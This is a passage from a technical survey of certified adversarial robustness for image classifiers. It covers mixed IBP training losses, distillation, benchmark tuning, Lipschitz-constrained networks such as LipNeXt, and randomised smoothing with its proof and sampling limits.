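SABR, which Müller, Eckert and colleagues introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), applies IBP to a small part of the threat model. For each image, it proceeds as follows:

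1. Run PGD to find an altered image within ε of the original.
2. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1. If necessary, move the altered image inwards until a box of radius λε around it fits inside the threat model.
3. Pass this small box through the network with IBP and compute the loss from the resulting margins.

SABR is PGD training when λ = 0 and IBP training when λ = 1. In the toy network with a1 = a2 = 1, suppose that PGD finds the worst point (1, 0) and λ is 0.2. SABR moves the centre to (0.8, 0), so the box runs from 0.6 to 1 in x1 and from −0.2 to 0.2 in x2. Each hidden unit is at most 1.2 in this box, so the bound on s is 2.4. The true maximum over the whole square is 2, and IBP on the whole square gives 4, so SABR's bound is much closer to the true maximum if the attack finds the right region. If PGD stalls at (−0.5, 0), both units are inactive throughout the small box and the computed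 bound is 0. This is below the true maximum, so SABR's loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

MTL-IBP, one of three methods that De Palma and colleagues propose, is simpler. It computes the attack loss and the IBP loss over the full threat model and takes a weighted average:

L = α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv.

A second method, CC-IBP, averages the margins and computes the loss once from the result. The third, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the two losses. De Palma and colleagues call a loss "expressive" if increasing a single parameter raises it continuously from the attack loss to the verified loss. SABR and their three methods meet this definition. They argue that this flexibility matters more than the exact formula, and report that careful tuning of any of their three methods improved on the best earlier results for TinyImageNet and a reduced-size version of ImageNet.

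De Palma and colleagues found that for SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, the best α isn't necessarily the one that brings the mixture closest to the true worst-case loss. The final accuracies also depend on the verifier used after training. A weaker verifier needs a larger α, because it can prove less about a network whose bounds are loose.

The best values of α can be very small. Melis and colleagues varied it between 0.0005 and 0.05 in their own mixed loss on TinyImageNet. Lowering α raised clean accuracy throughout. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but it collapsed when α became too small. The initial rise suggests that the larger values had been restricting the network unnecessarily. The IBP loss can be far larger than the attack loss, so a small weight can still have a strong effect on training.

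### Why the certificate stays valid

A mixed loss below log 2, or 0.69, no longer certifies an image. Take the toy network with a1 = a2 = 1 and suppose again that PGD stalls at (−0.5, 0), where the margin is 1.5 and the attack loss is 0.20. IBP bounds the margin below by −2.5, so the verified loss L_ver is 2.58. With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.44, yet the network is wrong at (1, 0), where the loss is 0.97. The mixed loss is never less than α · L_ver, so dividing it by α gives an upper bound on L_ver. But the mixed loss would then have to be below 0.069 to certify an image, and most of it would usually come from the attack loss.

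This doesn't affect whether the final certificate is valid, because a certificate applies to a network with fixed weights. After training, a sound verifier takes those weights and a test image and tries to prove that no allowed change to the image alters the prediction. The proof doesn't depend on how the weights were found, so it would be just as valid if they came from training with a faulty attack or from a random guess. A poor training loss can only reduce the number of images for which a proof succeeds.

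Training can therefore use any approximation that works. De Palma and colleagues used a one-step FGSM attack with a random start in most of their experiments, although a network trained with FGSM alone can lose its robustness to PGD. Several methods run the attack over a larger radius than ε, so L_adv is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A mixed loss still has an advantage over PGD training when the attack stalls. In the example above, the attack loss gives no gradient for either output weight, but the IBP term still reduces both.

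### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Even with these mixtures, networks trained for certification have much lower clean accuracy than adversarially trained ones. Two papers from 2026 try to close this gap by distillation, training a student network to imitate a teacher network. In both, the teacher has the same architecture as the student and has had ordinary adversarial training.

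*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for the distance between the teacher's features on the unaltered image and the student's features under attack. Features are the values just before the last layer. The worst-case distance is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss, but IBP gives an upper bound. If a student's feature lies between 1 and 4 and the teacher's value is 2, the squared distance is at most 4, which occurs when the student's feature is 4. Adding up these maxima over all features bounds the total squared distance. CC-Dist mixes the attacked features with the ends of the intervals, using the same α as CC-IBP.

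Melis and colleagues compare output probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, is MTL-IBP with an attack term that trains the student to give the attacked image the same probabilities the teacher gives the unaltered one. The IBP term doesn't involve the teacher. They point out that ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling however large the correct class's margin gets, while AD-CERT's attack loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gives 0.7 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", the student's ideal margin between them is log 7, about 1.95, and a larger one would increase the loss. Smaller margins may also make it easier to keep the intervals narrow, though Melis and colleagues don't test this separately.

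The published results for AD-CERT and CC-Dist are close. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT has 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy, and CC-Dist has 81.55% and 64.60%. In a direct comparison by Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of images and CC-Dist 59.80%. But they ran CC-Dist with a different teacher and with settings chosen for AD-CERT, and it scored 4.8 points lower than in its own paper. The comparison therefore probably overstates AD-CERT's advantage. Melis and colleagues partly acknowledge this, saying that more tuning might reduce the gap.

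### Tuning every method equally

Unequal tuning affects many comparisons in this field. *Certified Training* reports that SABR improved on all existing methods across the usual benchmarks, in some cases by a relative margin of more than 25%. *CTBENCH* retrained the main methods with the same schedule, the same verifier and systematic tuning. Nearly all did better than their original papers reported, and the advantage of the recent methods shrank considerably.

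Kaulen and colleagues went further and compared the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy that each method can reach. A trade-off is on the Pareto front if no other configuration of the same method is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They searched for these fronts with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next configuration. They ran 300 trials for each method and benchmark, 100 from each of three random seeds. The search covered about 12 to 15 hyperparameters at once, including the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up, the training radius and the mixing weights.

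During the search, they estimated certified accuracy with methods that need little compute, trying IBP first, then CROWN-IBP, then CROWN. Afterwards, they ran α,β-CROWN on networks from the resulting front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows one tuned network per method, chosen from the front for comparison with the *CTBENCH* result.

| Benchmark | Method | Clean, *CTBENCH* | Certified, *CTBENCH* | Clean, new search | Certified, new search |
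|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| | SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.59% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
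| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% | 19.82% | 32.12% | 21.60% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% | 22.14% | 30.82% | 22.20% |
| | SABR | 30.58% | 20.96% | 42.10% | 27.42% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

Mixing in an attack helps a lot at the two smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP beats IBP by more than ten points in clean accuracy and more than eight points in certified accuracy. SABR tends to be better when clean accuracy matters more, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy matters more.

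At 8/255, by contrast, plain IBP certifies as many images as MTL-IBP, and MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is about three points higher. Another IBP network on the front, with 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, halves that gap. Gowal and colleagues reached 32.04% certified accuracy at this radius in 2018, so eight years of work have added about three points. On MNIST at 0.3, all four methods score between 93% and 94%.

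Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. On TinyImageNet, one tuned IBP network has 34.24% clean and 20.79% certified accuracy, compared with 28.85% and 20.46% for the original SABR result. But SABR, the newer method, does much better than IBP when both are well tuned. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, part of the improvement came from keeping more weight on the clean loss during training. Later versions had dropped the gradual change in κ as unnecessary.

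The same caution applies to distillation. AD-CERT's 28.19% on TinyImageNet was the best certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison, which mostly used results from *CTBENCH*. Tuned MTL-IBP reaches 30.67% with nearly the same clean accuracy and no teacher. At 8/255, AD-CERT's 35.84% is slightly above every result in the table, but the half-point margin is within the variation that Kaulen and colleagues saw between training runs. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, only SortNet is clearly higher at this radius, with 40.39%, and its architecture limits how far it can stretch distances.

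At 8/255, the AD-CERT network's accuracy under AutoAttack is less than a percentage point above its certified accuracy, so better verifiers would add little. The best adversarially trained networks keep more than 70% accuracy under the same attack. Certified accuracy falls short of that mainly because networks trained for certification are less accurate, both with and without an attack.

### Cheap and complete verification

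At a perturbation radius of 2/255, much of the progress depends on compute-intensive verification. De Palma and colleagues' original MTL-IBP network has 80.11% clean accuracy. CROWN certifies 51.35% of the test images, and a complete verifier certifies 63.24%. At 8/255, CROWN certifies 34.64% for their network and a complete verifier certifies 35.44%, a gain of less than one percentage point.

The ranking of methods at 2/255 also depends on the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained several published configurations and certified them with CROWN alone. The CROWN-IBP network came first with 53.97%, followed by IBP with 53.21%, MTL-IBP with 50.09% and SABR with 46.29%. The mixed methods have an advantage only after branch and bound, partly because their developers chose settings that worked well with a complete verifier. These methods therefore lose less clean accuracy but need more verification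 time.

α,β-CROWN took an average of 47 seconds per image for networks trained with MTL-IBP at 2/255, so certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for one network takes about five and a half days on an H100 data-centre GPU. For networks trained with IBP, the average was about 7 seconds. Verifying the MTL-IBP front took about 1,311 hours, compared with 237 hours for the search that produced it. For SABR, verification took 1,585 hours.

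The verifier spent most of this time on images that it decided slowly or never decided. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the totals to 208 and 227 hours. It lowered certified accuracies somewhat but left the fronts almost unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues describe this as a more than tenfold saving in time, but their figures give a factor of between six and seven. They recommend that researchers design training methods so that networks take little compute to verify, instead of running verifiers for longer to gain a few more certificates.

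### Tuning on the test set

For all the new results in the table, Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings by their accuracy on the test images, which they call a "clearly problematic practice" but followed because it seems to be common in this field. The certificates are still valid, since each one is a proof about a particular image. But the share of test images certified is not an unbiased estimate of the share on new images.

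With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 64% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. If someone compares hundreds of settings and keeps the best, its score will usually be partly due to luck. Random variation between training runs adds to this. Kaulen and colleagues trained each setting only once during the search. When they retrained the chosen settings with three seeds, some that had been on the front were worse on average than others.

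To check the effect of tuning on the test set, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. The fronts tuned on the test set were better than the new ones everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods perform on new images. Some of the drop may instead come from having fewer images to train on. Even so, it seems safer to treat the 64.5% at 2/255 as optimistic for new photographs, and to give no weight to differences of a few tenths of a point.

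### Network size and full ImageNet

Nearly all of these results come from one architecture, CNN7, with five convolutional and two fully connected layers. Apart from its batch normalisation, it has the same layout as the largest network that Gowal and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 in 2018, with about 17 million parameters and 230,000 hidden units. The standard network for certified training has therefore hardly grown in eight years, while the largest adversarially trained network on the RobustBench list has about 366 million parameters.

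Kaulen and colleagues also tried narrower, wider, shallower and deeper versions at 2/255. A wider seven-layer network gave some of the best trade-offs, but the standard-width network and even a five-layer one also contributed to the combined fronts. They limited verification to 300 seconds in this experiment, which may have favoured the smaller networks. Jovanović and colleagues also report that larger networks improve certified training only marginally. With extra data, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 has gained about one point of accuracy under attack each time the network doubled in size.

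The ImageNet results for this family of methods use images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, which have about a twelfth as many values as full-size ones. Gowal and colleagues trained a wide residual network on these images and certified 6.13% of them at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, compared with the 0.1% that a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. By 2022 the best figure was 9.54%, and De Palma and colleagues report that their mixed losses improved on this by a large margin. They contrast the 9.54% with an adversarially trained network that has 57.70% accuracy under attack on full-size ImageNet, at four times the radius. The comparisons by Kaulen and colleagues and by Melis and colleagues in 2026 use no dataset larger than TinyImageNet. No one seems to have published an ℓ∞ certified accuracy from this family of methods for ImageNet at the usual 224 × 224 pixels.

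## Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz network's weights fix a single bound on how fast its scores can change anywhere in the input space. Certifying an image therefore takes one ordinary prediction and one division, whereas IBP and linear relaxations compute new bounds for every image. SortNet is a Lipschitz network for the ℓ∞ norm, and it certified the most CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison. Most other Lipschitz networks use the ℓ2 norm, and researchers have trained some of them on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

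### From a margin to a radius

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. Write mⱼ(x) for the margin against wrong class j and Lⱼ for the Lipschitz constant of that margin. A change δ can lower the margin by at most Lⱼ‖δ‖, so the margin stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < mⱼ(x) / Lⱼ.

The smallest of these ratios over all the wrong classes is a certified radius.

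Bounding the whole vector of scores is often easier. If that vector has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, each margin has a constant of at most √2·L, because subtracting one score from another is a dot product with a vector of length √2. The radius is then the margin divided by √2·L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, uses this form. With L = 1, a margin of 0.2 gives a radius of about 0.141, or 36/255, the smallest radius that papers in this area usually report.

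A network applies its layers in sequence, so the product of their Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1.

In the two-unit network, the first layer sends (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), which stretches every vector by √2. Adding the two hidden units to get s contributes another factor of √2, so the Lipschitz bound for s is 2. The correct class has a constant score c, so the same bound applies to the margin. With c = 2.5, the certified ℓ2 radius around the origin is 1.25. This radius is exact because s reaches 2.5 at (1.25, 0).

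Yet this certificate doesn't cover the ℓ∞ square of radius 1, whose corners are √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin. The origin is robust throughout that square, since s never exceeds 2 there. Proving this from the Lipschitz constant would require c to be above 2√2 ≈ 2.83, whereas the semidefinite relaxation requires only 2.41.

### When the product of norms is tight

The product of the layers' norms is usually far too large a bound for an ordinary network, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, together they leave every vector unchanged. But each has norm 2, so the product is 4. Ten such pairs give a bound of about a million when the true constant is 1.

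An orthogonal matrix, for which WᵀW = I, preserves the length of every vector. A chain of orthogonal layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, equal to the product of the layers' constants. The toy network's first layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, so the network's product bound is exact.

Training can also make the product smaller without exact orthogonality. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) found that the bound was several orders of magnitude smaller on networks trained to keep it small than on ordinary ones. The bound can still be loose. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained this way at a radius of 0.141. The bound certified 46.1% of the predictions, and attacks showed that at least 33.4% weren't robust, which leaves about a fifth undecided.

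A large margin guarantees little robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small. In a plot by Brau and colleagues, the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Orthogonal layers, activations and residual blocks

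One way to get orthogonal weights is to add a penalty on WᵀW − I to the training loss, but the weights then end up only close to orthogonal. Another is to compute W from unconstrained parameters θ with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2 × 2 matrix, this exponential is a rotation, and training adjusts its angle.

Convolutions are harder, because making each small kernel orthogonal doesn't make the convolution orthogonal. A Fourier transform turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate matrix for each frequency, and the convolution is orthogonal if all these matrices are. BRONet, which Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, computes each of them as

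W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

(with complex conjugates in the transposes). This reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector's length stays the same. Some earlier layers approximate an orthogonal matrix with a truncated series or an iterative method. Lai and colleagues found that the iterative method can fail to produce an orthogonal matrix, which would invalidate the certificate.

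The choice of layer otherwise seems to matter less than the data. Lai and colleagues tried seven kinds of layer in similar networks for CIFAR-10, all trained with 4 million synthetic images, and certified between 76.4% and 78.3% of the test images at 36/255. Without the synthetic images, BRONet certified 70.6%.

The choice of activation can also make a network less steep than its Lipschitz bound allows. For example, a ReLU network with one hidden layer, where both layers have norm 1, can compute |x|/2 but not |x|, because each unit responds on only one side of zero. The MaxMin activation sorts its inputs in pairs, replacing (a, b) with (max, min), which preserves the norm of the input vector. If the inputs are x/√2 and −x/√2, subtracting the smaller output from the larger and dividing by √2 gives exactly |x|.

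Residual blocks, which add a layer's input to its output, can make the Lipschitz bound grow quickly with depth. If the added branch g has constant 0.1, the usual bound for x + g(x) is 1.1, and 32 such blocks give a bound of 21. LiResNet, a 2023 architecture, makes the branch linear, so the block is the single matrix I + W and training can control its norm directly. The convex potential layer keeps a ReLU in the branch but scales it so that the whole block has a constant of at most 1. Its simplest one-dimensional case is x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|, so the added connection keeps the slope at 1 for negative inputs, where ReLU alone is flat.

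### Are these networks too restricted?

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes weak results on large datasets as a central criticism of Lipschitz networks, which often underfit even CIFAR-100. One possible explanation is that a Lipschitz constant of 1 rules out the functions a good classifier needs.

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant to 1 does not reduce the accuracy it can reach unless we also require large margins. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and exactly the same predictions.

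With two classes, large margins needn't reduce accuracy either. Any classifier's score can be replaced by the distance to its decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This new function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, makes the same predictions, and certifies every image out to the true boundary. It remains uncertain whether a particular architecture can represent such a function and whether training will find it.

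Brau and colleagues describe two partial answers to the first of these. Networks that sort their activations can approximate any Lipschitz function, but the proof uses a constraint in the ℓ∞ norm and doesn't transfer directly to ℓ2. Residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any function with the same constant. This has been proved only for a single output, and the question is still open for several outputs, as in a classifier with many classes.

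Lai and colleagues argue from learning theory that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every training image a large margin. Their theorem limits how far the average margin loss on the training images can fall below the error rate on new images. This limit depends on a complexity term, which they bound by L times the average input length, divided by the margin τ over which the loss falls from 1 to 0. CIFAR-10 images have an average length of about 29, so with L = 1 the theorem rules nothing out unless τ is above 58. A radius of 108/255, the largest in their tables, needs a margin of only 0.6. The theorem therefore doesn't establish their argument at these sizes, though the argument may still be right.

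### Training for margins

An image is certified at radius ε when its margin exceeds √2·L·ε, so the loss has to reward margins of about that size. Leino and colleagues add an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·L·ε, and train with ordinary cross-entropy. Suppose the correct class scores 2.0, the runner-up scores 1.5 and L is 1. At ε = 0.25 the extra class scores 1.85, which is below the correct class's score, so the image is certified. At ε = 0.5 the extra class scores 2.21, which is higher than the correct class's score, so the image isn't certified.

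EMMA, the loss Hu and colleagues use for LipNeXt, raises the scores of the wrong classes before computing cross-entropy. The size of each increase depends on the image, so training pushes mainly for a larger radius against the class that is close.

Lai and colleagues' loss instead reduces the weight of images that already have a large margin. It multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after its score has been lowered by a fixed offset. With β = 2, the loss on an image with p = 0.9 is reduced to a hundredth of its value. On ImageNet, this change alone raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. The new layers and a change to the architecture brought it to 37.6%.

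### How LipNeXt works

LipNeXt (ICLR 2026) uses neither convolutions nor attention. Hu and colleagues avoided attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Each block adds a learned value at every position in the image, mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some channels sideways, and applies the inverse of R. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix M and a nonlinear activation.

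**Updates on the orthogonal manifold.** An ordinary gradient step would stop R and M from being orthogonal. The optimiser instead multiplies each matrix by exp(A), where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix (Aᵀ = −A) computed from the gradient. Because exp(A) is a rotation, the result is still orthogonal. Computing it exactly takes too long, so for the smallest steps LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2. For the largest steps that use this formula, the error stretches a vector by at most 2 parts in 10 million. These errors accumulate because they never shrink a vector, so at the end of each epoch the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Training without this step lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3%.

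**Spatial shifts.** A network needs a way to combine neighbouring positions. LipNeXt moves a sixteenth of the channels one position in each of four directions, with values wrapping around at the edges. A shift only rearranges values, so it preserves length exactly. Without shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

Hu and colleagues justify the choice with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around preserves length only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Their proof has a gap, and the claim fails when the kernel is as large as the image. For example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves length on a row of three pixels. The theorem holds for kernels much smaller than the image, and the certificate doesn't depend on the theorem.

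**β-Abs.** This activation takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels, three quarters by default, and leaves the others unchanged. With β = ½, it is equivalent to MaxMin with one rotation before it and another after it. It can bring distant inputs together, since 3 and −3 both become 3, while orthogonal matrices and shifts can't.

After the last block, L2 pooling reduces each channel to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions. The resulting vector has the same L2 norm as the full set of features, so pooling doesn't shrink the overall scale before the final classification.

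### Deterministic certificates on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two ℓ2 radii. The table gives results for 36/255, which allows an attacker to change one pixel value by 36 steps or 1,296 values by one step each.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | None | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | None | 49.3% | 37.6% |
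| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | None | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | None | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The largest LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, but its certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than that of BRONet trained with synthetic images. Those images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points, nearly as much as LipNeXt's 3.6-point lead over BRONet trained without them. LipNeXt's advantage in clean accuracy is larger, at 4.7 points. Hu and colleagues don't report an ImageNet result for LipNeXt with synthetic data, so it isn't known whether combining the two would add their gains together.

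At radius 1, the LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. The only other Lipschitz network in the comparison at this radius is the small LiResNet, with 18.8% and 14.2%. Training the same LipNeXt architecture for the larger radius, which requires larger margins, lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. Randomised smoothing had already reached 56% certified accuracy at about half that radius in 2019, with probabilistic certificates.

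Hu and colleagues report no accuracy under attack, so it is unclear how much of the nearly 16-point gap between clean and certified accuracy at 36/255 comes from looseness in the bound. The October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues cites no newer Lipschitz classifier for ImageNet.

### What more parameters buy

To study scaling, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1. Each row below has about twice as many parameters as the previous one. The first three columns keep the depth at 32 layers, and the last three keep the width at 2,048 channels.

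| Width | Clean | Certified | Depth | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% | 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Each doubling of the network's width adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of the gains shrinking. Each increase in depth helps less than the last, and going from 64 to 128 layers doesn't help. With the network fixed at a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

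On all 1,000 classes, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255. If each doubling kept adding 0.9 points, certifying half of the images at 36/255 would take nearly ten more doublings, or almost 2 trillion parameters. Two networks are far too few to establish a rate, but increasing size alone doesn't look like an efficient way to certify more images.

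Compute is less of an obstacle for these networks than one would expect from their parameter counts. An epoch on eight H100 GPUs takes 17.8 minutes for the largest LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, whose Fourier transforms need high-precision complex arithmetic.

On small datasets, larger networks can have lower certified accuracy at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such falls to robust overfitting. Their results with synthetic images support this, as the 256-million-parameter network then certified 54.9% at 108/255 and one twice as large certified 55.8%. Brau and colleagues cite a separate estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

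### Low precision and the stated bound

LipNeXt's certificate assumes that every matrix is exactly orthogonal. Hu and colleagues trained the network in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two or three decimal digits. Training in low precision doesn't by itself invalidate a certificate, but they don't report the precision they used for evaluation or how far the final matrices are from orthogonal.

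Rounding to bfloat16 can change a weight by up to 0.4%. If this made each of the 64 matrix multiplications in a 32-layer LipNeXt stretch some vectors by 0.2%, the product of the norms would be 1.14 instead of 1, and a claimed radius of 1 would be valid only up to 0.88. The 0.2% is only an illustration, and the true error may be much smaller.

Rounding also affects the network's intermediate values. A Lipschitz constant can't account for this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. For small, normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray searched for false certificates on test images at the usual radii and found none. In the 16-bit format float16, which is more precise than bfloat16, his method couldn't certify any input. It can't certify any network in which a layer's number of inputs times the relative rounding error reaches 1. For bfloat16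 that happens at 256 inputs, and the largest LipNeXt has 5,792 channels. GPUs usually add up 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which reduces the error, but Murray's theory doesn't yet cover this.

Networks that aren't orthogonal by design have a further weakness, because their certificates depend on norms that must be computed. The commonly used power method approaches a spectral norm from below, so stopping it early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, 2025) showed that Leino and colleagues' program could compute a constant of zero for a network with two tiny weights, and then certify every output at every radius.

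Murray's replacement approaches the norm from above and tracks its rounding error. It took about three minutes on a laptop for a network with 1,024-unit layers, so a similar check of LipNeXt's trained weights looks feasible.

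## Randomised smoothing of large classifiers

Randomised smoothing bounds how fast a classifier's prediction can change, without restricting its layers. It builds a smoothed classifier g from an ordinary network f, called the base classifier. For each image, g predicts the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the new distribution overlaps heavily with the old one. How often f returns each class therefore can't change much, even if f is erratic at individual points.

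Lécuyer and colleagues had already used randomised smoothing to train the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier, but the radius they could prove was smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) found the largest radius provable from the vote alone.

### The theorem and its proof

Let p be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of the image x to class A, and suppose that p is above ½, so that A wins the vote. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The theorem is that g predicts A at x + δ for every change δ with Euclidean length below

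R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

To prove it, fix δ and let S be the set of points where f returns A. We know only that a noisy copy of x lands in S with probability p. We want to find the smallest possible probability that a noisy copy of x + δ lands in S.

1. **Compare the two clouds.** At a point z, the density of noisy copies of x + δ divided by the density of noisy copies of x is exp((δ · (z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²). This ratio grows as z moves in the direction of δ.
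2. **Construct a bad set.** Let H be the half-space of points with δ · (z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p). The noise along any one direction is normal with standard deviation σ, so a noisy copy of x lands in H with probability p, the same as for S. The density ratio is at most some number t inside H and above t outside it.
3. **Show that no set is worse.** S and H have equal probability around x, so the part of S outside H has the same probability as the part of H outside S. Moving the cloud by δ multiplies the probability of the part outside H by at least t, and that of the part inside H by at most t. After the move, S is therefore at least as probable as H.
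4. **Compute the worst case.** A noisy copy of x + δ lands in H with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This exceeds ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Step 3 is the argument behind the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which gives the best test for telling two distributions apart. The general theorem also uses the probability q of the runner-up class and gives the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With q = 1 − p, this reduces to the formula above.

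The radius can't be improved without knowing more about f, because S might be H itself, in which case the vote flips just beyond R. This happens for a linear classifier, where g equals f and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary. For a deep network, g may be robust well beyond R.

Salman and colleagues (2019) prove the same result in another way, by showing that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. This quantity is zero when the vote is tied, so dividing it by 1/σ gives R, following the same rule as for Lipschitz networks, which divides a margin by a Lipschitz constant.

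### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their certification procedure has four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as A.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns A.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence limit for p, which has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true value.
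4. If the limit is above ½, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The copies in step 2 have to be new because A was the most common class among the first 100, so its share of them is likely to be higher than its true probability.

If σ = 0.5 and about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get class A, the lower limit for p is 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the certified radius is about 1.16. With only 1,000 copies and the same share of votes, the limit would be about 0.977 and the radius about 1.00.

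Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. If f assigns all n noisy copies to the same class, the highest lower confidence bound on that class's probability is α^(1/n), where α is the allowed chance of error. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this is 0.99993, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ, even if f returns the same class for every possible input. The maximum radius grows very slowly with n, and certifying 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all assigned to the same class.

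Cohen and colleagues' summary of their ImageNet results contains a slip. It lists a radius of 2 as certified with σ = 0.5, but the largest certifiable radius, 3.8σ, is then only 1.9. The result presumably belongs to their network with σ = 1.

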